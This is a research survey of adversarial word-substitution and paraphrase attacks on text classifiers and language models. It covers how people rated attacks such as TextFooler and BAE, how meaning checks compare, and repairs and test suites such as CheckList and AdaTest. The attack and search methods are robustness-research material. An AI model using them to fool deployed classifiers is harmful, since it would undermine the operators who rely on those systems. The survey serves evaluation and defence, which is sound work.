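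Larger human studies have examined word-substitution attacks, which replace words one at a time with supposed synonyms until the model's prediction changes. The best-known attack, TextFooler, picks replacements whose embeddings are close to the original word's. Morris and colleagues studied TextFooler and an attack based on a genetic algorithm. The inventors of both attacks claimed high success rates and said the changes kept the meaning.

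Morris and colleagues suspected that earlier studies had asked people the wrong question. Raters asked how similar two texts are tend to give high marks to texts that share most of their words, even when the one word that differs reverses the meaning. Morris and colleagues instead showed raters the two texts side by side, with the changed characters highlighted, and asked how strongly they agreed, from 1 to 5, with the statement "The changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning." Ten people judged each pair, and an average of 4 ("agree") counted as a pass.

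TextFooler's changes received an average rating of 3.28, and the genetic attack's received 2.70. In one example, TextFooler turned a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The same criticism partly applies to the scale that Ribeiro and colleagues used for single rewrites. Its top mark mentions meaning, but a rewrite needed only a 4 to be accepted, and raters may have given a 4 to texts that merely looked alike.

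Morris and colleagues then raised TextFooler's similarity thresholds to levels at which people agreed that the meaning was preserved, and added a grammar checker. The average ratings on three collections of reviews rose to 3.94–4.18, and the attack's success rate against BERT fell from 85–93% to 5–14%. Most of the fall came from requiring individual words to be more similar, since removing that requirement alone brought the success rate back to 53–87% on the reviews. So most of the reported weakness came from faulty synonyms, but some of it was real. In one example that passed the stricter checks, changing "Skip the film" to "Skip the films" changed BERT's classification of a review.

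Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) estimated in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* that between 96% and 99% of successful attacks on BERT by four methods do not preserve meaning. The methods were TextFooler; PWWS, which takes synonyms from WordNet; and BERT-Attack and BAE, which use BERT itself to suggest words that fit the context.

Hauser and colleagues had people rate single replacements rather than whole altered texts. They collected 100 replacements from each attack, showed each one within a short fragment to five workers, and asked whether the change preserved the fragment's meaning, on a scale from 1 to 7. A replacement passed if its average score was at least 5 ("somewhat agree"). Of TextFooler's replacements, 24% passed.

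Most attacks replace several words, and Hauser and colleagues counted an attack as meaning-preserving only if every replacement passed. If q is the share of replacements that pass, and p(i) is the share of attacks that replace i words, then

share of attacks that keep the meaning ≈ Σᵢ p(i) · qⁱ.

With q = 0.24, an attack that replaces one word has a 24% chance of passing. The chance falls to 5.8% (0.24²) with two words and 1.4% (0.24³) with three. If 10% of attacks replace one word, 20% replace two and 70% replace three, about 4.5% of all attacks would pass (0.1 × 24% + 0.2 × 5.8% + 0.7 × 1.4%). Using the real counts, Hauser and colleagues got around 4% for TextFooler.

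Raising q to a power assumes that replacements in the same text pass or fail independently. Hauser and colleagues acknowledge that this is false, because each replacement affects the choice of the next, but they believe it makes their estimate too generous. Readers are probably less willing to accept a text with several changes, even if each would be acceptable alone. The estimate could also be too strict, because some texts may be easy to paraphrase, so that good replacements occur together. In the extreme case, where each text receives either only good replacements or only bad ones, 24% of the three-word attacks would pass instead of 1.4%. The 96% figure therefore depends heavily on the assumption, but the conclusion that most of these attacks change the meaning does not, since three in four of TextFooler's single replacements failed.

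Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, asked about validity and meaning separately. They had 378 people judge texts from nine word-substitution attacks on three collections of reviews. Participants first labelled texts as positive or negative without seeing the originals. They later saw other altered texts beside their originals and rated from 1 ("no") to 4 ("yes") whether the meaning was preserved.

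Participants gave the expected label to 71.86% of the altered texts. Dyrmishi and colleagues stress the remaining 28%, but participants also disagreed with the recorded label on 11% of the unaltered texts, so the attacks account for only about 17 points. The average rating for meaning was 2.11, close to the answer "somehow". Both studies covered the four attacks in this table:

| Attack | Single replacements that keep the meaning (Hauser and colleagues) | Whole attacks that keep it, estimated (Hauser and colleagues) | Altered texts that keep their label (Dyrmishi and colleagues) | Meaning preserved, from 1 to 4 (Dyrmishi and colleagues) |
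|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 24% | about 4% | 85.9% | 2.47 |
| PWWS | 13% | slightly under 4% | 74.8% | 2.09 |
| BERT-Attack | 7% | under 2% | 71.1% | 2.07 |
| BAE | 3% | about 1% | 55.4% | 1.70 |

The two studies rank the attacks in the same order, although they used different texts and questions. They also show that an attack can change a text's meaning without changing the label people give it. Nearly all of TextFooler's attacks failed Hauser and colleagues' test of meaning, yet people gave its altered reviews the original label almost as often as they did with unaltered reviews. A classifier that changes its prediction on those reviews is therefore usually wrong. With BAE, readers chose the expected label only slightly more often than they would have by chance.

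### Can people do better with single words?

The scores may be low because the algorithms are careless, or because it is hard to replace single words without changing the meaning. Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues investigated this in *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021) by giving the task to people. After some practice, 43 crowd workers tried to make RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, misclassify 170 film reviews. They could only replace individual words, and had to preserve the meaning and grammar. After each round they saw how the classifier's prediction had changed.

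The workers changed the classifier's prediction on 48.8% of the reviews. Other people then rated the sentiment of the altered reviews, and their ratings matched the original label for only 58% of those that had fooled the classifier. Roughly a quarter of the workers' attempts therefore produced a valid adversarial example. TextFooler fooled the classifier on 99.4% of the same reviews, and 93% of its successes kept their sentiment. The workers' valid examples read about as naturally as the algorithms', and the workers needed an average of 10.9 queries for each, compared with about 515 for TextFooler.

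So people can find valid single-word changes, but they are no better at it than the best algorithm. TextFooler's 93% does not show that it preserves meaning. One reviewer called a film "one of the dullest movies" they had ever seen. TextFooler changed "dullest" to "neatest", which reverses the remark, and the classifier's label changed to positive. The raters still gave the review the lowest possible mark for sentiment, presumably because the rest of it made the writer's opinion plain. Writers of long reviews express their opinion more than once, so reversing one phrase rarely changes the label a reader would choose.

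Mozes and colleagues suggest that attacks may need to rephrase whole expressions instead of replacing single words. Ribeiro and colleagues had already done this using translation, but experts in their study rejected some of the results, which shows that rephrasing needs checking too.

### Comparing the checks

A search over thousands of rewrites needs an automatic check of meaning, and researchers have used several. Ribeiro and colleagues expected their translation-based semantic score to penalise unnatural sentences, but "Where is the people gathered?" still passed. The score is too lenient on prepositions and favours common words, which may be why "is", one of the most common words in English, could replace "are" with little penalty. Because the score is a product of word probabilities, a small, predictable word hardly affects it, even when the meaning depends heavily on that word.

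Most word-substitution attacks check meaning by comparing embeddings, usually with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. In the ratings that Hauser and colleagues collected, replacements with higher similarity were more likely to keep their meaning. But a high score for a whole sentence doesn't guarantee that its meaning is preserved. BAE required a sentence similarity of at least 0.936, yet human raters accepted only 3% of its replacements. The requirement doesn't limit how different the individual words may be, and one wrong word barely changes the embedding of a long sentence.

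How an attack applies its threshold also matters. TextFooler compared each new version of a text with the previous version, so small changes could add up to a large difference from the original. When Hauser and colleagues kept the same thresholds but compared every version with the original, TextFooler's success rate fell from 85.0% to 25.0% on news items and from 90.5% to 49.2% on business reviews.

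*Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026) compared sentences that reversed an original with faithful restatements of it. In all 180 comparisons, the restatement moved the embedding 2.6 to 10.3 times as far as the reversal did, so a threshold that admitted the restatements would also have admitted the reversals. The reversals shared most of their words with the original, while the restatements shared very few, and the paper argues that this difference makes embeddings look worse at handling negation than they are. The practical problem remains for anyone checking paraphrases, because a reversal usually needs only a word or two, while a thorough paraphrase replaces most of the sentence.

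Two-way entailment, which requires each text to imply the other, detects reversed meanings better than embedding-based measures do. *LexFlip* (2026) compared the two approaches on French legal sentences, reversing each sentence with a small edit such as removing the negation or changing "before" to "after". One embedding-based measure gave identical sentences 1.000, reversed ones 0.982 and unrelated ones 0.193, so the reversal lowered the score by only 2% of the gap between identical and unrelated sentences. With two-way entailment, the reversal lowered the score by 67% of that gap, and the check ranked 93.3% of the cases correctly.

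The entailment model gave a French sentence paired with itself an average score of only 0.78, although every sentence implies itself, so a strict threshold would reject perfect paraphrases. Researchers therefore need to test a threshold on identical sentences before trusting it. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* requires a score of at least 0.75 in both directions, but it uses a different entailment model and English text, so the French result does not show that its threshold is wrong. Implication is also hard to apply to questions, because it is a relation between statements, and a question is neither true nor false.

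A language model used as a judge can check conditions that a similarity score cannot capture. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* prompts the judge to check whether two questions rest on the same assumptions, have the same answer and could replace each other in the same context. *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* also has the judge check whether specialist terms remain equivalent. But its judge gives a single verdict on whether both the meaning and the correct answer stay the same, so it is unclear from a rejection which condition failed.

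It is less clear how reliable such judges are. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025), which trains models that screen text for harmful content, tested its judge on 1,379 sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. A judge can match such ratings well on average and still confuse paraphrases with near-paraphrases. The paper lists "Let's move on to another topic." as a paraphrase of "I cannot assist with that." A screening model scored the two sentences 0.72 and 0.96, and the paper presents the smaller gap after retraining as an improvement. But changing the subject is not quite the same as refusing, so the original difference in scores may have been partly justified.

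A model used as a judge might also favour its own paraphrases. *PTEB* (2025) used Gemma 3 both to write paraphrases and to rate their similarity to the originals from 0 to 5. Gemma gave its own paraphrases 4.26 and those of two other models 4.44 and 4.39, and the other models also rated Gemma's paraphrases highly. These ratings are some evidence against favouritism, but they would not reveal a mistake that all the judges make.

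Judges can be unstable too. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had GPT-4o-mini choose the better of two answers to the same request. On some questions its verdict never changed, while on others it changed as much as 46% of the time. Choosing the better answer is more a matter of taste than deciding whether two questions mean the same, so judges of equivalence may well be steadier. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested how judges respond to reworded instructions and found no feature of the wording that consistently made different models agree more. Judges may therefore be sensitive to rewording, which is the fault researchers use them to detect.

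Human ratings are the standard for all these checks, but they vary with the question and the instructions. In a trial run by Hauser and colleagues, many workers agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" preserves the meaning, apparently because both words fit the same sentences. The researchers had to add an explanation and an example, and they included pairs with obvious answers to catch careless workers. Even with Morris and colleagues' clearer question, only about five of the ten raters typically chose the same point on the scale. Agreement was much higher in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, where people judged whether two sets of instructions described the same task. It reached 0.78, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

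Combining checks can work well. *Same Question, Different Answers* uses both a language-model judge and two-way entailment, and people who reviewed about 1,250 of its pairs agreed that 92% to 98% asked exactly the same thing. The remaining 2% to 8% still matter, because the individual rules of Ribeiro and colleagues flipped only 1% to 4% of correct predictions. Faulty paraphrases are also likely to be more common among the pairs on which a model changes its answer, since a different question often has a different answer. Reviewing randomly chosen pairs can therefore underestimate the share of faulty paraphrases among apparent bugs, so people should also review the pairs on which the answer changed.

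## How are the bugs fixed, and how far does the repair reach?

Ribeiro and colleagues repaired their models by data augmentation. They added altered copies of the training examples, with the original labels, and retrained. They used only the rules that at least 20 of their 26 experts had accepted, which left four rules for the questions about photographs and 16 for the film reviews.

To see why this can work, suppose "film" appears in 100 favourable and 50 unfavourable training reviews, and "movie" in 50 favourable and 100 unfavourable ones. A classifier can learn that "film" signals a favourable review. Applying (film → movie) and (movie → film) adds a copy of every review with the other word. Each word then appears in 150 favourable and 150 unfavourable reviews, so it no longer helps predict the label. The rule (What NOUN → Which NOUN) works more simply, by giving the photograph model the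 "Which" questions its training data lacked.

To check the repair, Ribeiro and colleagues applied the same rules to validation inputs that the model had handled correctly. A model without these faults would make no errors on the altered inputs. They also measured errors on the ordinary validation data, in case retraining had done harm:

| Model | Errors on rule-altered inputs | Errors on ordinary validation data |
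|---|---|---|
| Photographs, original | 12.6% | 44.4% |
| Photographs, retrained | 1.4% | 45.7% |
| Film reviews, original | 12.6% | 22.1% |
| Film reviews, retrained | 3.4% | 21.3% |

Retraining removed most of the errors on altered inputs. On ordinary data, one model got slightly worse and the other slightly better. Ribeiro and colleagues attributed both changes to random variation between training runs.

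The 12.6% for the photographs is probably the share of altered questions that the model got wrong, not a flip rate. The four rules' separate flip rates add up to only 11.5%, so the rules together can't flip more than that.

The altered inputs came from validation data, so the retrained models had seen the rewrite rules but not those sentences. A model could pass this test by learning to treat "Which" as "What" before a noun, and still fail when someone writes "Name the type of road sign". The experiment shows that the repair carries over to new sentences, but it didn't test new kinds of rewording. Iyyer and colleagues' retraining has the same limit because it used the same sentence templates for the repair and the test.

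Holding back some of the rules during retraining would test how far the repair reaches. Two of the four photograph rules introduce contractions, as in "Who's holding the baby?" and "Where's the jet?". A researcher could retrain the model on the "Who's" rule and test it on the "Where's" rule to see whether it had learned about contractions or only about "Who's". A researcher could also run the whole search again on the retrained model and count any new rules. Ribeiro and colleagues report neither test.

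### Rephrasings written by people

A test can also use rewordings produced independently of the repair. For *Cycle-Consistency for Robust Visual Question Answering*, Shah, Chen and colleagues (2019) had people write three rephrasings of each of 40,504 questions about photographs. The writers knew the correct answer and had to keep it the same. Other workers then checked the 121,512 rephrasings and sent 1,320 back. Shah and colleagues used this collection, VQA-Rephrasings, only for testing. *Contrast and Classify* (2020), which describes a later training method for the same task, also used it only for testing.

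Their consensus score, CS(k), measures how consistently a model answers a question correctly across the original wording and three rephrasings. It is the share of all possible subsets of k versions in which the model answers every version correctly. If a model gets three of the four versions right, its CS(1) is 75%. Its CS(2) is 50%, because three of the six possible pairs contain only correct answers. Its CS(3) is 25%, and its CS(4) is zero.

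Shah and colleagues' repair is a form of consistency training, which penalises a model when its answers to different versions of an input don't agree. The model first answers a question about a photograph. A second network uses the photograph and that answer to write a new question, which the model also answers. Because a model could be consistent by always giving the same answer, the penalty compares the second answer with the correct answer to the original question. Shah and colleagues also applied the penalty only after 5,500 training steps, since two untrained networks might learn to satisfy it with useless questions and answers.

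| Model | All four versions right, before | After | Accuracy on rephrasings, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BUTD | 34.47% | 42.55% | 51.22% | 52.58% |
| Pythia | 39.49% | 44.30% | 54.20% | 55.65% |

The share of questions with all four versions right rose much more than accuracy did. This can happen when correct answers are concentrated in fewer questions. For example, a model that gets three of the four versions right on each of two questions has six correct answers but no complete set. If it gets four right on one question and two on the other, it still has six correct answers but now has one complete set. The repaired models were noticeably more consistent but only slightly more accurate on reworded questions, and Pythia still got all four versions right less than half the time. The repair did help with wording it had not used, but the gain was far less dramatic than the fall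 from 12.6% to 1.4%.

People who are trying to fool a model depart even further from the original text. In *Break it, Imitate it, Fix it*, Sinha, Balashankar and colleagues (2023) studied ANLI, an entailment dataset that people wrote over several rounds, each time looking for examples that fooled the current model. They trained BERT on the human attacks from one round and tested it on later rounds. Adding machine-made attacks that were not based on the human examples, such as word substitutions, to the training data made the model less robust to human attacks. Adding attacks from a generator trained to imitate the human ones raised accuracy on two later rounds from 32.5% to 43.4% and from 29.4% to 40.2%.

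ANLI's writers composed new statements instead of paraphrasing old ones, so this experiment doesn't measure oversensitivity directly. Its result is still a good reason not to assume that training on small edits protects a model against large ones.

### What a quick repair reveals

How easily a fault disappears can also help explain it. In *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019) fine-tuned models on a small number of altered examples. They reasoned that if a model recovers without losing accuracy on the original data, that data probably lacked variety. If it can't recover, the weakness probably lies in the model. If it recovers but gets worse on the original data, the altered examples probably follow some pattern of their own.

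On one entailment test, which added the words "and true is true" to the second sentence, the ESIM network recovered more than 90% of its lost accuracy after training on 100 examples, less than 0.03% of its original training data. Misspellings were much harder to repair. Neither of the two entailment models recovered much of the accuracy it had lost, and a version of ESIM that also read individual letters did no better.

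After training on 400 examples, BiDAF regained more than 60% of the performance it had lost on Jia and Liang's misleading sentences, but its score on ordinary questions fell. Liu and colleagues think the model exploited the fact that the misleading sentence always came last in the paragraph. Jia and Liang had already shown that retrained models could learn to ignore the last sentence. Such a model does better on the test without getting better at identifying which sentence answers the question, and it misses any information in the last sentence of an ordinary paragraph.

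The bugs that Ribeiro and colleagues fixed seem to have come from too little variety in the training data, since the errors mostly disappeared and ordinary accuracy held up. This explanation is especially plausible for the "Which" questions. But their study and the one by Liu and colleagues each used the same method to make training and test examples, so the models in either study may have recovered quickly by learning to handle only one kind of edit.

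### When an accepted rule is wrong

Augmentation copies the old label onto the new text, so if a rule changes the right answer, the model trains on a wrong label. Thorne and colleagues found that rules for factual claims often deleted "only". Deleting it turns the false claim "Only Mars has moons" into the true claim "Mars has moons", which augmentation would add to the training data with the label "refuted".

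A model that trains on enough of these copies can learn to ignore "only". This is overstability, the opposite of the fault the training is meant to fix. The check on rule-altered inputs would not catch it, because those inputs also keep their old labels, so a model that ignored "only" completely would get a perfect score. Ordinary validation data would reveal the problem only if it contained enough claims that depend on the word.

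The threshold of 20 experts lowers this risk but doesn't remove it. A rule could be accepted even if up to six of the 26 objected, and accepting it means accepting every copy it makes, including the few faulty ones. This probably matters little for the film reviews, where the accepted rules rarely affect the verdict.

Shah and colleagues' experiments suggest how much training on faulty questions can reduce accuracy. When they trained on every question their second network wrote, accuracy on the ordinary test fell by 3.4 to 4.8 points compared with the preceding version of each model. After they added a filter that kept a question only if the model already answered it correctly or its embedding was very close to the original's, all three models ended up slightly more accurate than before the repair. However, the filter also discards valid rewordings that look very different from the original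 and that the model gets wrong, which may be the most useful ones to learn from.

### Repairs for misspellings

Ebrahimi and colleagues used HotFlip for adversarial training, in which a program attacks the model throughout its training and adds the altered texts to each batch. Unlike a fixed set of rules, these attacks change as the model does. After training, they ran a new attack on the finished classifier:

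| Training of the news classifier | Errors on clean text | Success of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.27% | 98.16% |
| With random character replacements | 8.60% | 95.63% |
| With noise added to the character embeddings | 8.03% | 87.43% |
| With HotFlip's replacements | 7.65% | 69.32% |

HotFlip's replacements gave the best protection, but more than two thirds of the attacks still succeeded. The classifier also made about 47 fewer mistakes on the 7,600 clean test items.

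Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the searches used in training and in the final attack. To save time during training, they computed one gradient for each text and made all the most promising replacements at once, altering 20% of its characters. The gradient estimates each replacement's effect as if the rest of the text stayed the same, so the chosen replacements may not work well together. The final attack uses beam search, which recomputes the gradient after each replacement, so it can find combinations that were absent from training. Training against this stronger search would take many gradient computations for each text instead of one. The classifier was also trained and tested only on replacements, so the 69.32% doesn't cover insertions and deletions.

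Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, corrected the text before it reached the classifier and left the classifier unchanged. Their corrector represents each word by its first letter, its last letter and an unordered count of the letters in between, so "beautiful" and "beuatiful" have the same representation. It then uses the rest of the sentence to predict the intended word.

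They tested the corrector on BERT, which had learned to classify film reviews. The attacker could swap, drop, add or mistype letters inside longer words, and tried every possible change until one fooled the classifier. For a second change, it kept the most damaging first one and searched again. The table gives BERT's accuracy:

| Defence | Clean text | One edit | Two edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% |
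| Data augmentation | 90.2% | 41.0% | 15.8% |
| Adversarial training | 89.6% | 47.0% | 20.2% |
| After the Deadline, an existing spelling checker | 89.0% | 67.0% | 55.0% |
| New corrector, leaving unknown words as they are | 89.8% | 68.0% | 58.5% |
| New corrector, replacing unknown words with "a" | 88.3% | 75.0% | 68.0% |

In tests by Pruthi and colleagues, data augmentation made BERT easier to fool, and adversarial training hardly helped. They found that the models had learned the misspellings in the training data but could not cope with misspellings of other words. HotFlip's results may differ partly because Ebrahimi and colleagues had 120,000 news items to misspell, while Pruthi and colleagues had fewer than 9,000 reviews.

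Replacing an unknown word with "a" loses information, yet it protected BERT better than a version of the corrector that looked the word up in a larger vocabulary. That version got 6.9% of words wrong, against 10.6% for the one that wrote "a". Pruthi and colleagues explain the result by sensitivity, which they define as

sensitivity = number of different outputs / number of misspellings tried,

averaged over many sentences. If an attacker tries 20 misspellings and the corrector turns them into three different sentences, the sensitivity is 15%. Each different sentence is another chance to fool the classifier. Writing "a" gives the attacker fewer chances, with a sensitivity of 11.3%, compared with 14.7% for the larger vocabulary and 30.3% when unknown words pass through unchanged.

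But the corrector also replaces correctly spelled words it doesn't know. On another task, deciding whether two sentences are paraphrases, it changed some names, and accuracy on clean text fell from 89% to 84%. *NeuSpell* (2020), a toolkit of later spelling correctors, reports better results on the film reviews than Pruthi and colleagues did under most of the attacks.

### Combining answers to several altered copies

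Hauser and colleagues' defence against synonym attacks also changes the text before classifying it. During training, they replaced the 40% of words that mattered most to BERT's prediction, excluding very common words, with random words that had fairly similar embeddings. To classify a new text, they made eight copies, replaced 40% of the words in each at random, and added up BERT's scores for each label, since an attacker's chosen words are unlikely to survive in all eight copies.

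Training on the altered texts reduced TextFooler's success rate from 85.0% to 52.4% on news items and from 90.5% to 29.8% on business reviews. Combining the answers for the eight copies lowered it to 3.9% and 4.4%. Accuracy on unattacked text fell by less than a point on both collections. Without the training, using the eight copies lowered accuracy by 2.8 to 6.7 points, because BERT hadn't been trained on text with so many replaced words.

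The figures below 5% overstate security because Hauser and colleagues ran the attacks on BERT alone and applied the eight copies afterwards. The attacker therefore could not search for words that would fool the combined system. They acknowledge this and expect such a search to be difficult, but they did not try it. Because the replacements are random, the same text can also receive different labels on different runs, even though the repair is meant to reduce instability.

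The original labels may also no longer fit the rewritten training texts. Hauser and colleagues had found that most synonym attacks change the meaning, and they call it debatable whether a text with 40% of its words replaced is still a valid input. They defend training on such texts because the attacks alter text just as freely. That makes sense for stopping these attacks, but a model trained this way may also learn to overlook words that matter.

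### Repairs for large language models

*Hallucination-R1* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applied the same approach, finding damaging paraphrases and training on them, to large language models. It trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write semantically equivalent adversaries instead of searching for them. A paraphrase received no reward if a larger model judged that it changed the meaning. Rewards were higher for varied paraphrases and, in a second stage, for those that made another model get a factual question wrong that it had previously answered correctly. Yu and colleagues report that fine-tuning a question-answering model on the results improved its accuracy on paraphrased questions.

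Useful training paraphrases were hard to get. The trained writer produced varied ones, but the judge accepted only 87.5% of them on one set of questions, so without this check about one training question in eight would have a doubtful label. Qwen3-8B, an open model that the researchers simply asked for paraphrases, kept the meaning 98.7% of the time. But its paraphrases differed far less from one another, and a model learns very little from near-copies, even though they are safe to label.

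Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, avoid retraining the whole model. They start from the observation that harmless changes to a prompt often push the model's internal numbers in a consistent direction. If M(x) is the score that the model gives an answer and δ is a random change to the prompt, then

bias = E[M(x + δ) − M(x)],

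where E is the average over many random changes. "Debiasing" subtracts a correction b from the score, so that the model uses M(x) − b. It needs no correct answers, because it takes the model's own output on the unaltered prompt as its reference.

Suppose a model answers "yes" when its score is above zero. A prompt whose correct answer is "yes" scores 1, but typos lower the score to −0.5 on average. Subtracting b = −1 raises the altered prompt's score to 0.5, which corrects the answer. But the same correction also raises the scores of clean prompts. A clean prompt whose correct answer is "no" goes from −0.8 to 0.2, so the model wrongly answers "yes".

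A single correction for every prompt is therefore a blunt tool. On one example task, Zhou and colleagues found a suitable constant in only two of six combinations of model and type of change. Their better version calculates a different correction for each prompt from the model's internal features, using a linear formula fitted to examples. They tested it on classification tasks that the models did well on until the prompts changed. The percentages are averages over tasks, with the loss and the change on clean prompts relative to the accuracy on clean prompts:

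| Model | Change to the prompt | Accuracy lost | Share of the loss recovered | Effect on clean prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | Format | 26.2% | 20.1% | −4.9% |
| Olmo 3, 7 billion weights | Format | 16.7% | 67.8% | −3.7% |
| Qwen 3, 8 billion weights | Format | 17.9% | 93.4% | −2.9% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | Typos, markup and odd characters | 21.3% | 66.4% | −16.4% |
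| Olmo 3, 7 billion weights | Typos, markup and odd characters | 26.9% | 51.1% | −12.8% |
| Qwen 3, 8 billion weights | Typos, markup and odd characters | 2.8% | 55.2% | −1.1% |

The format results are more convincing, because Zhou and colleagues fitted the correction on one set of formats and tested it on others. The correction for typos can hurt performance on clean prompts enough to cancel its benefit. For Llama, a rough calculation from these averages suggests that more than half of all prompts would need to contain typos for the correction to be worth using. None of the changes reworded the question, so the results don't show whether debiasing would help with paraphrases.

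The method also depends on the errors shifting scores in the same direction. If typos raise one prompt's score from −1 to 0.5 and lower another's from 1 to −0.5, both answers become wrong, and no single constant can correct both. A correction that varies with the prompt can help only if the model's features predict which way the score will move. Zhou and colleagues also found tasks on which the changes improved accuracy, so there was nothing to repair. Applying the method also requires access to the model's weights, which rules out most commercial models.

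Fine-tuning is the obvious alternative, for example with LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights. Zhou and colleagues cite a 2025 comparison by Seleznyov and colleagues in which LoRA gave no consistent gain in robustness across 52 tasks, even with varied prompts. In Zhou and colleagues' own examples, LoRA worked when they supplied correct answers for both clean and altered prompts, and debiasing sometimes added to the gain.

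For tasks that require a written answer instead of a label, Zhou and colleagues applied the correction inside the network, with mixed early results. Altered prompts lowered Qwen's score on school maths problems by 34.3 points. Correcting the features at layer 8 recovered 68.8% of that loss, while correcting them at layer 32 made the loss 79.5% larger.

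## How did rewrite rules become test suites?

The search for semantically equivalent adversarial rules (SEARs) finds rules that cause errors in one particular model. Nobody knows beforehand which rules will turn up, and a different model needs its own search. A test suite instead starts from a list, written in advance, of what a model should be able to do and which changes to a text should not matter. The same list can then be used to check any model.

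Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) took this second approach in *Beyond Accuracy* with CheckList, a testing method with its own software. The team, which included all three inventors of SEARs, borrowed from behavioural testing in software engineering, where a tester checks what a program does with given inputs and ignores how it works inside. CheckList therefore needs only black-box access, like the search for SEARs.

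### Three types of test

CheckList is a table for the tester to fill in. Each row is a capability, such as handling negation, names, synonyms, the order of events or typos. Each column is one of three types of test.

A minimum functionality test is a set of simple examples with known answers. To test negation, Ribeiro and colleagues wrote a template with slots for a negation, a positive verb and a thing, which produces sentences like "I didn't love the food." Google's commercial sentiment service got 76.4% of these wrong. A directional expectation test changes the input in a way that should move the output in a known direction. Adding "You are lame." to a tweet to an airline should not make it more positive, but Google's score rose noticeably in 34.6% of cases with insults like this.

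An invariance test changes the input in a way that should not affect the output, and the model passes if the output stays the same. To test place names, Ribeiro and colleagues collected tweets to airlines, which did not need labels. A program replaced the place name in each tweet, so that a request for flights to Cuba became one for flights to Canada, and the model classified both versions. The model failed if its label changed and its probability moved by more than 0.1. If the label changed because the probability of "positive" fell from 0.70 to 0.40, that would count as a failure, but a fall from 0.52 to 0.45 would not.

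The table gives the failure rates on five invariance tests for three commercial services and two research models:

| Change that should not matter | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different place name | 7.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% | 7.6% | 6.4% |
| Different person's name | 2.4% | 15.1% | 9.1% | 6.6% | 2.4% |
| Different neutral word | 9.4% | 16.2% | 12.4% | 10.2% | 10.2% |
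| Random web address or username added | 9.6% | 13.4% | 24.8% | 11.4% | 7.4% |
| Two neighbouring letters swapped | 5.6% | 10.2% | 10.4% | 5.2% | 3.8% |

Cuba and Canada are different places, so replacing one with the other doesn't meet the definition of a SEAR. An invariance test requires only that the correct answer stay the same. A model that fails the test has made a mistake, but it isn't oversensitive in the strict sense, because the meaning changed.

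The last row of the table includes typos such as "thakns" as a legitimate test. Two years earlier, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin had contrasted their bugs with attacks that deliberately misspell words. The two positions are compatible because CheckList swaps letters at random instead of searching for the most damaging swap. But CheckList widens the definition of a bug to include failures caused by careless spelling as well as by different wording.

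Some of the old rules reappear in the new tests. CheckList's software includes contractions among its ready-made changes, and one published failure comes from replacing "organized" with "organised", a change much like the earlier rule (color → colour).

Other tests expose faults that no SEAR could find, because a model can give the same wrong answer however a sentence is reworded. The three commercial services, for example, misjudged between 90% and 100% of sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't."

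### Did the checklist help people find bugs?

Ribeiro and colleagues first tried CheckList with the Microsoft team responsible for one of the services in the table. The team already tested its model extensively and had fixed many bugs that customers reported. In a session of about five hours, the team thought of roughly 30 tests and had time to implement about 20. They found many previously unknown bugs, but the paper doesn't say how many, and there was no comparison group.

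A controlled study followed. Eighteen people with experience in language processing spent two hours, including instructions, testing a BERT model that decides whether two questions are duplicates. Six worked without help, six received the list of capabilities, and six received the list and the template software. These are the averages per person:

| | No help | List of capabilities | List and templates |
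|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Examples per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198 |
| Capabilities tested | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Bugs worth investigating | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

Most of the gain came from the list, which more than doubled the number of bugs found. The templates produced far more examples but added less than one bug per person. Participants rated the severity of their own bugs, though a new rater gave nearly identical totals. Because time was short, participants wrote only minimum functionality tests. The study therefore supports using the list to think of tests, but it did not measure how well people write invariance tests, the type closest to SEARs.

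Once people have written a suite, others can easily reuse it. *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2023) applies the 53 published tests for duplicate questions to 19 other models, with 60 million to 13 billion weights. Every model scored above 89% on the ordinary test set, but accuracy on the CheckList tests fell as low as 51%. Larger models generally did better, up to a point, and accuracy on some individual tests dropped by 10% as size increased. These models are now old, but the study shows how a fixed suite makes models comparable, since a separate search on each one would have produced 19 different sets of rules.

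### AdaTest: a language model proposes, a person chooses

In *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models*, Ribeiro and Lundberg (2022) criticise CheckList for relying on people to imagine the bugs. They also criticise the 2018 method for finding only inconsistent answers to paraphrases. Their system, AdaTest, uses a large language model to write the tests.

The tester starts with a few examples on a topic, such as negated praise. AdaTest puts seven of them into a prompt for OpenAI's language model GPT-3, which writes dozens of similar ones. AdaTest then runs these on the model under test and sorts them by how badly that model fails. The tester reads only the top few, rejects any with a wrong expected answer, and files the rest by topic. The accepted tests go into the next prompt, so later suggestions move towards the tested model's weak points.

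In one session, a sentiment model gave "This is not good" zero probability of being positive. After several rounds, the tester reached "I didn't think the eggs were very good", which the model rated positive with a probability of 0.94. This is again a search for inputs that make one model fail, but a person decides where to look and what the right answer is.

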